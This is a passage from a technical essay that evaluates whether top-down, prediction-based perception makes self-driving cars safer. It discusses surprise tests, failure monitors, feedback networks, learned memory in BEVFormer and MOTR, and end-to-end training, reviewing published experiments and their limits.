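The second level's other task is to reduce surprises before they happen. The ghosts in hidden places do this because the planner already leaves room for them. When a hidden space comes into view, the sensors either confirm the ghost or remove it, and the car is ready for both. The software could also respond to brake lights far ahead by widening its predictions for all the traffic in between. If a truck blocks another driver's view of the car, the software could raise the probability that the driver will pull out.

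### Ambiguity and novelty

Prediction error is a poor signal for an object that is equally ambiguous in every frame. Suppose a classifier gives a road user the same scores ten frames in a row: 55% cyclist, 40% pedestrian and 5% car. If the world model predicts those scores, the error is zero, even though the object's class is still uncertain.

Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, also propose a fast level and a slow one, and argue that ambiguity and novelty, as well as surprise, should trigger the slow level. In their design, similar scores for two or three classes suggest an ambiguous object, and nearly equal scores for every class suggest an unusual one. The slow level then works through possible explanations and runs yes-or-no checks on the image, such as whether the object has wheels. They think this is necessary because a cyclist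 is defined by what the person is doing, and no fixed set of visual features covers every tricycle, recumbent and flower-covered bicycle.

When something appears suddenly, there is no time for queries, so the fast level could send the planner a "credible set", the smallest group of classes whose probabilities add up to a required total. The scores above are the paper's own example, for a person walking a bicycle. The most likely class is "cyclist", which is wrong, but a 95% credible set contains both cyclist and pedestrian. If the planner chooses an action that is safe for both, it will be safe at least 95% of the time.

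This guarantee holds only if the scores are calibrated, and 95% still leaves an error in one case out of twenty. As Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge, there may also be no action safe for every class in the set. In Tempe, though, slowing down would have been safe whether the object was a cyclist or a pedestrian.

### Can more caution make a car less safe?

Jha and colleagues say that the second level's additions all make the model more conservative and "can only enhance the safety" of its approximation to the real world. They argue that faults in this kind of reasoning cannot make the model less safe. The claim follows from their definition of a safely approximate model, because adding a ghost can only remove actions from the list of those that look safe.

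But a moving car has to do something even when the list is empty. Suppose a ghost appears ahead at 100 km/h, and another car is 20 metres behind. Continuing looks unsafe because of the ghost, and braking hard looks unsafe because of the car behind. If the planner brakes, the car behind could crash into it, because it needs a gap of nearly 24 metres if its driver takes 0.85 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The model would still meet the definition, since it never showed an unsafe action to be safe.

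The 2022 talk partly anticipates this by treating a shortage of safe actions as a reason to move the car to a better position, for instance by changing lanes. Jha and colleagues also recognise that protective functions can do harm. They describe a simple lane-keeping guard that might steer a car back towards a cyclist the main system was trying to avoid.

In town, the main drawback is that the car must drive more slowly. A car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.1 seconds needs about 5.8 metres to stop from 30 km/h. If a ghost could step out from behind any parked vehicle 3 metres ahead, the car would have to slow to about 21 km/h, and for a ghost 1 metre ahead, to about 11 km/h. A street with parked cars along both sides has many such places. Developers who expect too many false alarms may delay the car's response, as Uber did with its one-second delay before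 emergency braking.

Added uncertainty can also weaken the surprise test. If the second level responds to an error by raising the expected variance from 0.5 to 5, an error of 4 metres gives a d² of 3.2, which is below the limit. The car drives more cautiously, but the test no longer flags a fault that it would have flagged a moment earlier.

### Why a system could miss every red car

A small prediction error can also be misleading. Jha and colleagues give the example of a system that cannot see red cars. Its world model therefore contains none and predicts none. The next sensor readings match that prediction, so the error stays small until the system hits a red car.

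They call this a systemic fault, meaning one that affects a large class of inputs or lasts for a long time. Other examples would be a sensor that displaces every object ten feet to the left and software that regularly misreads stop signs. Their argument that small errors indicate a good model depends on excluding such faults during development. To do this, they would create a simulated world, give the perception software an artificial view of it, and compare the model the software builds with the simulated world. Repeating this over a few million simulated miles, some with rain and fog, should expose any class of objects that the software consistently misses.

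The method can find only faults that appear in the simulated situations. Testers who never thought to simulate a person pushing a bicycle across the middle of a block would not discover that the software mishandles that situation. The simulated images also have to resemble real ones closely enough for the software to make the same mistakes on both.

Different kinds of sensors could reveal some systemic faults on the road. Lidar does not rely on colour as a camera does, so it might detect the red car and produce a large error. But under the rule for a single surprising sensor, the software would ignore the lidar at first and correct the model only if the error persisted. A red car might also reveal the fault by hiding other vehicles, as the overturned truck would.

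### Rejected readings and slow drift

Some faults come from the filter's own settings. Many trackers discard readings that fail the surprise test, to keep false data out of the model. Suppose an engineer has set the predicted variance for a parked van to 0.01 and the sensor variance to 0.04, both too low, which gives an expected variance of 0.05. When the van begins to pull away, a reading 0.6 metres from the prediction gives a d² of 7.2, so the software discards it. The model keeps the van parked, so the next reading is further off and is discarded too. The prediction error reveals the problem in every frame, but the software treats it as a sensor error. Engineers can limit the damage by increasing the predicted variance after each rejection, or by restarting the track after several rejections.

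*Mutual Information Surprise* describes a related problem with measures based on how far an observation changes a system's beliefs. As data accumulate, each new observation changes those beliefs less and the system becomes "stubborn", so a rare but important reading may have little effect.

Drift has the opposite effect, because the model follows the faulty sensor. Suppose the measured distance to a parked car grows by 1 centimetre in every frame because a lidar unit is slowly slipping on its mount. With a gain of 0.5, the filter's prediction error settles at 2 centimetres, which gives a d² of 0.0008. After a minute the estimated distance is wrong by about 6 metres, and no reading has come near the limit. Most measures of surprise use one observation at a time, as *Mutual Information Surprise* points out, so they don't add up small changes. A comparison with the radar would expose the fault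 long before any test on the lidar alone.

### When the model and the sensor share a mistake

Prediction errors also stay small when the same mistake affects both sides of the comparison. This happens with the lane finder at the roadworks, because the model's prediction keeps the search close to the old line. Attackers can also deceive trackers and fusion software, so agreement over time or between sensors doesn't prove that an object is real.

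In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) compared prediction error with two other warning signs. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simple simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. One sign was disagreement among several copies of the predictor, which some systems treat as uncertainty. It stayed low in this test because all the copies were wrong in much the same way. The other was whether a system's safety estimates were consistent with one another, but estimates can be consistent and still rest on a false model. The cars that relied on either of these two signs hit an obstacle.

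The prediction error, the difference between the predicted and observed states, rose when the car entered the slippery area. Cao and Bansal's software uses recent errors to estimate how far the true state might be from the prediction, then selects an action based on the most dangerous state within that distance. The car turned away from the obstacle in time. They also report fewer failures in tests that included a robot arm.

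This is good evidence that comparing predictions with observations can reveal errors that internal checks miss. The red-car problem remains, however, because a learned network still has to turn each camera image into the observed state, and this network receives the prediction as one of its inputs. The statistical guarantee limits how often the error exceeds the allowed distance on average over a whole run, so it doesn't ensure that the estimate is right when the obstacle is near. Cao and Bansal also cap the allowed distance, because too large a value would make the software consider impossible states and act with needless caution.

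### What Roy and colleagues tested

Roy and colleagues built a two-layer monitor based on the proposal. Its first layer uses the Mahalanobis distance, which has the same form as the surprise test. It measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average for the class the network has chosen, relative to their usual spread. An existing method already did this, and Roy and colleagues added a second distance, computed from how much each feature contributed to the network's decision. The monitor raises an alarm if either distance is unusually large.

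They trained networks on one collection of images and tested whether the monitor could detect images from another. The table compares their monitor with the existing Mahalanobis method. "Caught" is the percentage of unfamiliar images detected when the limit is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5. SVHN is a collection of house number images.

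| Familiar images (network) | Unfamiliar images | Caught, existing method | Caught, Roy and colleagues | AUC, existing method | AUC, Roy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet50) | SVHN | 72.9% | 83.7% | 0.915 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet50) | ImageNet | 94.3% | 94.6% | 0.974 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 (WideResNet) | SVHN | 85.9% | 86.9% | 0.972 | 0.945 |
| SVHN (DenseNet) | ImageNet | 99.9% | 97.6% | 0.999 | 0.983 |
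| SVHN (DenseNet) | CIFAR-10 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.989 | 0.967 |

Roy and colleagues' monitor caught more unfamiliar images in three of the five comparisons, but had the better AUC in only one. They describe it as competitive, which seems fair. The results don't show that the added information generally helps.

The second layer examines context. It represents the objects in a picture as a network of relationships and calculates how likely each object's label is, given the positions, sizes and labels of the others. To test it, the team generated 106,060 pictures with objects in surprising places, such as an elephant where one would not normally be. The full layer reached an AUC of 0.980, compared with 0.589 for a version that used only the objects' appearance.

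As a simple baseline, they used the network's ordinary confidence (its softmax score), assuming it would be lower for objects out of context. This scored 0.043, which is far below chance. A score that low means the baseline did separate the pictures well but ranked them in the wrong order, as it would if the network were more confident about the misplaced objects. Reversing the ranking would give 0.957. The new layer beats this reversed baseline by 0.023, compared with 0.937 for the baseline as published.

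The accuracy results are more worrying for top-down perception. Adding context raised labeling accuracy from 77% to 98% on ordinary objects but lowered it from 69% to 30% on misplaced ones. Roy and colleagues regard this drop as consistent with the surprise that the monitor reports. If a car also used context to identify objects, the same expectation would cause it to mislabel most objects in unexpected places, and safety would depend on the alarm working every time.

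All of these tests used still images. The monitor predicted which features or objects belong together, but it did not have to predict the next frame, wait for confirmation or choose a response while a car was moving.

### Monitors that look for missed objects

More recent monitors are designed to predict when a detector has missed something. Most of them use the detector's internal signals and do not compare its output with a world model, so studies of them test the value of run-time checking but not of the full top-down design.

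*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that compares a detector's internal features with those of a separate, general-purpose vision network. A large difference suggests that the detector has missed a person. The monitor is meant to ignore unfamiliar images in which the detector still works, to avoid alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because too many are false. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people. When the monitor was set to reject about 5% of the images in which nobody had been missed, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted.

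Much of that gain comes from setting difficult images aside. A car cannot do that while driving, so it would have to slow down or use another sensor. Even in the accepted images, the detector missed about 15% of the people. The advantage also shrank in rain, snow and fog, where the detector found 71.4% of the people in the images this monitor accepted, compared with 68.3% for the best established method that did not use the second network.

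*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tests a monitor on recorded drives from nuScenes. The monitor summarises the activity inside a lidar detector over four frames, about 1.5 seconds, and estimates whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead. About 15% of the test frames contained such a miss. The monitor's AUC was 0.704 with four frames and 0.686 with one. The detector's own confidence had an AUC of only 0.436, again below chance, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and so more high confidence scores.

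The monitor's summaries also predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as they detected current ones, though Yatbaz and colleagues note that this may partly reflect current misses that continued. Combining the frames takes about 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so computing time is not a serious obstacle.

The monitor raises many false alarms. To catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also flagged 75.9% of the frames without one, compared with 81.8% for the single-frame version. At that setting, more than four out of five alarms would be false, and the car would get more than one false alarm a second. Catching 80% of the misses still meant flagging half of the good frames. The alarm also applies to the whole frame and does not identify the missed object, so a planner could not use it to work out where to leave room. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using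 the monitor alongside other evidence rather than as a safety mechanism on its own.

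## Does feedback make perception more reliable in experiments?

The monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested raises an alarm but leaves the detector's output unchanged. In other experiments, feedback changes the output. *On the role of feedback in visual processing* (Alamia, Choksi and colleagues, 2021) added prediction loops inside image-recognition networks and measured the effect on accuracy. *CogSense* (Kwon, Rahimi and colleagues, 2021) put a loop around an ordinary object detector. When the detections look implausible, the software adjusts the image and runs the detector again.

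### Predictions between the layers of a network

The lower layers of an image-recognition network respond to simple features such as edges, and the higher layers respond to whole objects. Alamia and colleagues added downward connections to ordinary feed-forward networks and trained each layer, or block of layers, to predict the activity of the one below. After a normal upward pass, the network updates every layer several times while the image stays the same:

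new activity = γ × (signal from below) + β × (prediction from above) + μ × (old activity) − α × (slope of the prediction error)

The weights γ, β and μ add up to 1. The last term changes the layer's activity so that it predicts the layer below more accurately.

Suppose noise pushes the activity of one unit up to 1.0, while the layer above predicts 0.4. With γ = 0.8, β = 0.1 and μ = 0.1, and ignoring the last term, the new activity is 0.8 + 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.94. With γ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, it is 0.76. A larger β removes more of the noise, but also more of any real signal that the layer above did not predict.

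Alamia and colleagues tested three networks. The smallest had three convolutional layers and classified the small photographs in CIFAR-10. ResNet18, with about 11 million parameters, classified similar photographs of 100 kinds of object. EfficientNetB0, with about 5 million, classified larger photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The team trained the connections on clean images, froze them, and then adjusted only the four weights in the formula, separately for each type and level of noise.

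The best value of β rose as the noise increased. A Kalman filter similarly relies more on its prediction when the sensor's variance is high. When ResNet18's blocks all shared the same weights, accuracy improved consistently, but the team called the gain "marginal". When each block had its own weights, accuracy rose by about 6% on average in the worst noise. EfficientNetB0 gained more than 20% in the worst Gaussian noise and more than 15% in the worst salt-and-pepper noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. Most of the useful feedback went to the lower layers.

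The larger gains depend on knowing the type and level of noise in advance. The team tuned the weights on images with the same noise as the test images, whereas a car would have to estimate the noise while driving and adjust its weights to match.

### One setting for every condition

*Predify* (Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues, 2021), a closely related project, also tested fixed weights. It added feedback to EfficientNetB0 and to VGG16, an older network with about 138 million parameters, and left the original connections unchanged. Each network therefore gives the same answers as the original before the first update, so any later change in accuracy comes from the updates. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs that each network classified correctly before any updates and after 15.

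| Noise level | VGG16, before | VGG16, after | EfficientNetB0, before | EfficientNetB0, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 71.5 | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| 0.50 | 35.6 | 38.6 | 57.7 | 56.2 |
| 0.75 | 16.7 | 18.5 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 1.00 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 17.0 | 23.6 |

Feedback made EfficientNetB0 more accurate in heavy noise but less accurate on clean images and in moderate noise. In a mix of clean images and images at the highest noise level, feedback would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 23% of the images were noisy. Even with feedback, the network is wrong on about three in four images at that noise level, so a car could not rely on it.

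The team then used ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The fixed weights reduced errors for several kinds of random noise but did not lower the average error across all 19 corruptions. After the team retuned the weights using Gaussian noise, the average improved for both networks, so tuning on one kind of noise can help with others. Feedback also improved a version of EfficientNetB0 that its developers had already made more robust. But the results depended on the network, and with ResNets, Choksi and colleagues struggled to find one set of weights that worked for every kind of noise.

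### Deliberate attacks

In *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020) used a different feedback loop. Their network predicts a label, generates image features that would fit that label, blends them with the features it extracted from the image, and then predicts again. They combined this loop with adversarial training and compared the resulting network with an ordinary adversarially trained one.

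On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network classified 42.3% of images correctly under the most damaging attack tested, and the feedback network 48.9%. Their accuracy on clean images was almost equal, at 79.1% and 78.7%. The feedback network did much worse under one other kind of attack, with 51.5% accuracy compared with 66.6% for the ordinary network, but the worst case matters more because an attacker would choose the most damaging method. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, accuracy in the worst case was only slightly higher with feedback, at 78.3% compared with 77.1%.

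It isn't clear how much of the gain came from feedback, because Huang and colleagues also added clean images and a penalty for poor feature reconstruction to the training. Their ordinary network was also a fairly weak baseline, since Madry's team had reached 46% on CIFAR-10 three years earlier, although with a different network and different attacks.

The small network that Alamia and colleagues tested also became harder to fool when β was larger. The prediction-error term, controlled by α, gave no such protection on its own and slightly reduced robustness when added to a network with feedback. They suggest this is probably because the prediction error emphasises the attacker's change, which the feedback connections have not learned to handle. Choksi and colleagues found that feedback helped on average against several attacks, though it reduced robustness in a few cases, and their networks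 remained far less robust than those with the best defences.

### Stronger baselines and equal computing

A weak baseline can make feedback look more useful than it is. Choksi and colleagues re-examined a predictive coding network that Wen and colleagues published in 2018. In the original results on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from about 60% without feedback updates to more than 70% after six. Choksi and colleagues raised the ordinary network's accuracy from about 60% to 70% by adjusting how quickly it learned. Adding standard layers that normalise activity raised it to 72% on average, which matched the feedback network. The same layers did not improve the feedback network similarly.

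They also found that the published rise in accuracy came from seven separate networks, each trained for a different number of updates. A single network stayed near chance for the first few updates and became accurate only in the last ones. In a car, such a network would have no useful output for the planner during those first few updates.

In a harder test, Alamia and colleagues compared their small feedback network with four ordinary networks, three of which had more parameters because of larger filters, more features or more layers. The feedback network did better than all four at every noise level.

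But networks with similar numbers of parameters can need very different amounts of computation, because the feedback network reuses the same layers in each update. With 15 updates, it makes 16 upward passes instead of one, plus the downward passes. If one upward pass took 10 milliseconds, 16 would take 160, already over the 100-millisecond limit for the whole pipeline. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary system the same computing time, perhaps by using a much larger network or averaging the answers of several. Choksi and colleagues compared each network with its own single pass, so their results do not show whether feedback is the best use of the extra time.

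The survey *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (2024) cites an attempt to extend predictive coding to more than 100 layers. Greater depth would bring these networks closer to the size of modern ones, but the comparison at equal computing time would still be needed.

### From still images to video and road scenes

These networks process one still image at a time, so they never predict the next sensor reading. They also predict pixels or internal features instead of the lists of objects that Jha and colleagues favour. The experiments therefore test whether feedback loops inside a network improve recognition, but not whether predictions from a world model do.

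CogSense is closer to the proposal because it uses information from earlier frames. It runs YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on video from a single camera. It then checks whether each object keeps the same identity, stays near its expected path and has a steady size. It also checks whether the contrast and amount of detail inside the object's bounding box are within their normal ranges, which the team derived from earlier correct and false detections.

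If enough of these checks fail, the software calculates a new contrast and runs the detector again. For example, if the brightest pixel in a box is 180 and the darkest is 60, the contrast is (180 − 60)/(180 + 60), or 0.5. To reach a target of 0.6, the software stretches the range by 12 at each end, to 48 and 192.

On one pedestrian video, this reduced the false-positive rate by 41% when the detector accepted every box with a confidence above 10%. On six harder clips, false positives fell from 88 to 77, whereas standard contrast enhancement without the plausibility checks raised them to 118. The checks therefore seem to have helped the software choose a better adjustment, although Kwon and colleagues did not separately measure how often the checks identified real errors.

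A pedestrian detector also has to keep its correct detections. Kwon and colleagues report the percentage of detections that were correct in each clip, which lets us calculate the number of correct detections. The loop removed two false positives in each of the first and sixth clips, but it also removed about 27 correct detections in the first and about 18 in the sixth. Two other clips gained about 28 and 10 correct detections. The figures for the second clip imply that correct detections fell from about 2,000 to 1,240, a drop so large that one of the figures may be a misprint.

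CogSense also derives its checks from objects that the detector has already found. If the detector draws no box around the woman beside the van, CogSense has no size or path to check for her. A contrast change triggered by another object might still help the detector find her, but its failure to detect her could not trigger the change.

Jha's 2025 slides, *Semantic Verification of Foundation Models*, compare the accuracy of a system called TrinityAI with that of a ResNet at recognising road objects when part of each object is hidden. TrinityAI's lower layer recognises objects with generative classifiers. Its higher layers use large multimodal models and logical rules, and send down predictions based on more abstract concepts and wider context.

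| Part hidden | ResNet, all objects | TrinityAI, all objects | ResNet, bicycles | TrinityAI, bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 95.5% | 57.2% | 66.3% |
| 30% | 83.2% | 94.7% | 12.5% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 79.2% | 93.1% | 2.4% | 31.4% |

TrinityAI was much more accurate than the ResNet on hidden objects, as one would expect if context helps. For people, however, the advantage was small. With half of the person hidden, TrinityAI was right 97.5% of the time and the ResNet 94.9%. The overall figures are also a poor measure of accuracy on bicycles, which made up only 1% of the objects.

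Feedback may not explain all of the gain, because TrinityAI also differed from the other system in having different classifiers, extra models and background knowledge. Testing TrinityAI with the downward predictions switched off would show how much they contribute. The figures also come from the group that built TrinityAI.

### What the brain evidence supports

The engineering case for top-down perception does not depend on how the brain works. But if feedback were essential to human vision, that might be a reason to expect it to help machines more than these experiments have found so far.

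A single upward pass through the visual system achieves a lot. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* notes that people and macaques can accurately recognise objects shown for less than 100 milliseconds. According to *Beyond core object recognition*, several kinds of evidence suggest that one upward pass is largely enough to recognise an object despite changes in its position, size and rotation. Partly hidden objects seem to need more than a single pass.

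Fast recognition doesn't by itself rule out feedback. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* reports that signals from one visual area can affect the area immediately below in as little as 10 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kar and colleagues as evidence that people need recurrent feedback to recognise difficult images. In recurrent processing, signals loop back or pass between cells at the same level.

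*Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* describes an experiment in which people saw images very briefly. As viewing time shortened, the first wave of brain activity peaked earlier, but information about the object's category peaked later. The researchers concluded that recurrent activity took extra time to make up for the weaker initial signal. A separate study, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, recorded electrical brain activity in 31 people and scanned the brains of 27. It found that recurrent activity substantially affected early visual areas first and object-selective areas later.

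These findings support recurrent processing, which can do many things besides predict. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, list more specific evidence from the visual and auditory cortex, where some cells seem to signal predictions or errors. In one finding, when images produced a large early response in higher face-processing areas, activity in the areas below was later lower, as if a prediction had cancelled part of the signal. In 1999, Rao helped propose the theory that feedback carries predictions. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* also found activity consistent with error signals, but it still describes the upward sweep as a simple and powerful first approximation.

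### Predictions built into the upward pass

A system can also use predictive information without sending signals down. Teufel and Fletcher (2020), in *Forms of prediction in the nervous system*, distinguish "constraints", which are built into upward processing, from "expectations", which depend on the current context and usually come from higher levels.

Vertical and horizontal edges, for example, are more common in natural scenes than slanted ones. The first visual area of the cortex has more cells for vertical and horizontal edges, and each of these cells responds to a narrower range of angles. Its structure therefore contains information about which edges are likely. In people who read English, cells that respond to words cover a region of the visual field that is wider than it is tall, which suits a line of text.

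A car's detector could learn similar constraints in training and encode them in its connections, for example that pedestrians are usually upright and that vehicles stand on the ground. It would then use these constraints in every frame without any feedback from the world model, so feedback that repeated them would bring little benefit.

Feedback has more to add when an expectation depends on the situation. A detector's fixed connections cannot encode the fact that somebody walked behind a van two seconds ago. Some form of memory has to supply it, though a tracker may be enough. Teufel and Fletcher argue that theories of predictive processing have neglected constraints. If they are right, the brain evidence supports a combination of learned constraints and changing expectations, but does not show that every layer of a machine should predict the one below.

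### Why this would not make a car safe

Even proof that the brain works by predictive processing would not give an engineer a failure rate for a particular car. The brain and the car have different sensors, components and training, so the same general design could be reliable in one and unreliable in the other. Matching human perception would also fall short of Jha and colleagues' target, which is far above the safety of a human driver.

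Feedback can also introduce errors of its own. Human vision makes some mistakes that may come from prediction, such as illusory contours, where people see the edge of a shape that nobody has drawn. Choksi and colleagues report that their feedback method made a network respond to such contours in a similar way. A car that adds edges to an image might report an obstacle that isn't there. Teufel and Fletcher also describe a theory that attributes some psychiatric symptoms to disturbances in how prior information affects perception.

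An engineer would have to test the feedback loop in the car itself, within the car's ODD, and count the errors the loop introduces as well as those it corrects.

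## Can a learned bottom-up system do the same job without an explicit loop?

Many newer detectors keep a memory of earlier frames and use it to interpret the next images. Supporters of learned systems argue that such a network, trained on enough driving data, gains most of the promised benefits of top-down perception without anyone having to write a model of the street or calculate a prediction error.

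### A grid that carries features forward

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFormer*, built a well-known network of this kind. It combines the images from six cameras into a view of the ground from above, divided into 200 by 200 cells about half a metre wide. Each cell holds 256 learned numbers, or features. For every new set of images, the network works as follows:

1. It converts each image into features without using earlier frames.
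2. It shifts the previous grid to allow for the car's own movement. At 30 km/h, with half a second between frames, the shift is about eight cells.
3. It updates each cell with features from the shifted grid. Other road users have moved too, so the network learns which neighbouring cells to draw on.
4. It updates each cell again with features from the parts of the images that show that patch of ground and the space above it.
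5. After six rounds of these updates, it outputs boxes and speeds for the objects and saves the grid for the next frame.

To measure what the memory contributed, the team trained a second version that did not use the previous grid.

| Measure on the nuScenes test set | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Overall detection score | 49.5 | 56.9 |
| Average precision | 43.5 | 48.1 |
| Average speed error | 0.84 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
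| Average position error | 0.59 m | 0.58 m |

Average precision makes up half of the overall score, and five kinds of error make up a tenth each. The better speed estimates therefore account for about 4.6 of the 7.4 points gained, and the better precision for 2.3. An ordinary tracker also estimates speed, so a pipeline with a tracker would already have much of this gain.

The result for hidden objects is stronger evidence for the learned design. Among objects at most 40% visible, the share the network found rose by more than six percentage points. A tracker can keep such an object in memory but can't help the detector find it again.

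BEVFormer is therefore only partly bottom-up. The stored grid affects what the network extracts from new images, so it acts as feedback to the interpretation software. Shifting the grid in effect predicts where everything stationary will be. But the network blends old and new features without comparing them, so it produces no prediction error that another component could check.

The network's memory is also limited in practice. Each training example had four frames drawn from about two seconds of driving, so training did not reward the network for remembering a woman who stays behind a van for ten seconds. An engineer can program an explicit model to keep her entry for as long as the van hides her.

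The memory takes little computing time. BEVFormer ran at only 1.7 frames a second on the graphics processor that Li and colleagues used, but initial image processing took nearly three quarters of that time. Cutting the six rounds of updates to one reduced the time spent on updates from 130 to 25 milliseconds and lowered the overall score on a separate set of drives from 51.7 to 50.1.

### Queries that follow individual objects

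Other networks keep a separate memory for each object. *MOTR* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) starts from a detector with a fixed set of queries, each a list of numbers that the network compares with the image features to find one object. It keeps these "detect queries" for new objects and adds "track queries" for known ones.

When a detect query finds a new object, the network turns the result into a track query, which it uses to find the same object in the next frame. It updates the query after each frame, so the query accumulates information about how the object looks and moves. If the object's score stays low for several frames in a row, the network drops the query. No separate software has to match boxes between frames. According to the survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), most of the best-known trackers that learn detection and matching together extend the same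 detector.

The network scored 37.1 for tracking accuracy with simple track queries. Missed objects, false detections and swapped identities all lower this score. Letting each query draw on its own earlier state raised it to 44.9, and training on clips of five frames instead of two raised it to 53.2. Identity swaps fell from 562 to 155.

On a set of dance videos, MOTR linked the same person across frames better than ByteTrack, a tracker that matches detections with hand-designed rules (40.2 against 32.1), but its overall tracking accuracy was lower (79.7 against 89.6). Zeng and colleagues call its detection of newly appearing objects "far from satisfactory". They think this is because training teaches the detect queries to ignore any object that a track query already follows. *MOTRv2* (2022) added a separate, pretrained detector to supply candidate objects.

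This weakness would affect the woman beside the van. A new object needs a score above an entrance threshold, which Zeng and colleagues set at values such as 0.6 or 0.8. Her first score of 0.4 is too low, so the network creates no track query for her and keeps no record of the patch, much as in the ordinary pipeline. Gong and colleagues found the same pattern when they steered a lidar by its history, which helped with known objects and much less with first sightings, so a system with either learned or explicit memory still needs a good first detection.

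### Can an engineer inspect a learned memory?

Critics of learned memory argue that nobody can read it. BEVFormer carries 200 × 200 × 256 numbers from one frame to the next, about 10 million, and none of them has a fixed meaning. An explicit list of 50 objects needs about 500 numbers, each with a name and a unit.

The difference matters most after a failure. Investigators could explain the Tempe crash second by second because Uber's software stored each object's class, history and predicted path as separate values. With a learned grid, they would have the boxes the network produced in each frame but would struggle to say what information the network had lost, or why.

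Track queries are easier to inspect, since each one belongs to a single object and produces a box in every frame. Engineers can also test a learned memory by deleting the query for a half-hidden pedestrian, running the same images again, and seeing whether the planned path changes. For a grid, they could blank out the cells behind the van. These tests show whether the memory affected a particular decision. They don't show that the network will remember the next hidden pedestrian, so engineers would have to repeat them over many scenes and treat the result as a statistical estimate.

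### What a hand-designed interface throws away

In a modular pipeline, the detector's list of objects omits most of the information the detector extracted from the image. That information may have included a pedestrian leaning forward or looking at a phone, but the list has no field for either. Engineers also train the detector to find all labelled objects, so missing a parked car 80 metres away can count as much as missing a child at the kerb.

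Joint training addresses both problems. The parts of the network pass features to one another instead of finished lists. During training, the software calculates how much each weight contributed to an error in the planned path and adjusts all the weights, including those that process the images. A detection error that spoils the plan therefore leads to a larger correction than one that doesn't.

UniAD, a research system from 2023, is the standard example. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), it marked a turning point by organising detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning around the final plan. The stages remained recognisable and were connected by learned queries, so a system can be trained end to end and still keep its internal structure.

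Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) went further with *EMMA*, a Waymo research model built on Google's Gemini, which handles text and images. EMMA receives camera images, a route instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions, and writes out the car's future positions as text. The only training signal it strictly needs is where the car went next. The researchers argue that interfaces between modules may adapt badly to new surroundings because engineers usually design them for particular scenarios. Training one model on planning, object detection and road layout together improved its performance on all three.

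But joint training doesn't always help every task. When BEVFormer learned to detect objects and map the road together, its detection score rose slightly, from 51.7 to 52.0, but its accuracy fell from 25.7 to 23.9 at marking lanes and from 80.1 to 77.5 at marking the road. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) adds that in a deep network with stages in sequence, planning errors have little direct influence on the earliest tasks. Training on those errors may therefore do little to correct the detector. Newer designs run several tasks in parallel to shorten the path, though the tasks can still conflict.

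The benchmark scores are also weaker evidence of better driving than they appear. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD had been validated only in open-loop tests, in which software compares a planned path with a recording and the plan does not affect what happens next. Hwang and colleagues, who report leading results on the nuScenes planning benchmark, acknowledge that many of its scenarios can be solved by extending the car's past path. A system could therefore do well in those scenarios without detecting pedestrians.

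### How much data does each design need?

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) gives the best-known mathematical argument against end-to-end systems. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua both worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

Suppose a system should fail at most once in a billion cases. If it fails twice in a billion, the first failure will appear after 500 million cases on average. Testers with far fewer cases can't tell the two failure rates apart. An end-to-end system therefore needs at least several hundred million test cases, and probably many more for training.

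A modular system can do better if an accident requires several things to go wrong together. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider three faults that each have a probability of one in a million. If the faults are nearly independent, with earlier faults multiplying the probability of the next by at most 1.1, the probability of all three is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, about 16 million test cases without any of the three faults would establish this with 95% confidence.

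Everything depends on that factor. They defend it by observing that vehicles in dangerous positions are close to the car and so easier to detect. The woman behind the van is a counterexample, since her position is dangerous precisely because the van hides her.

The factor can also be large when two sensors fail together. Suppose the camera software and the radar software each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. If the radar software misses half of the pedestrians the camera software misses, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 2,000 cases. The factor is then 500 instead of about 1.

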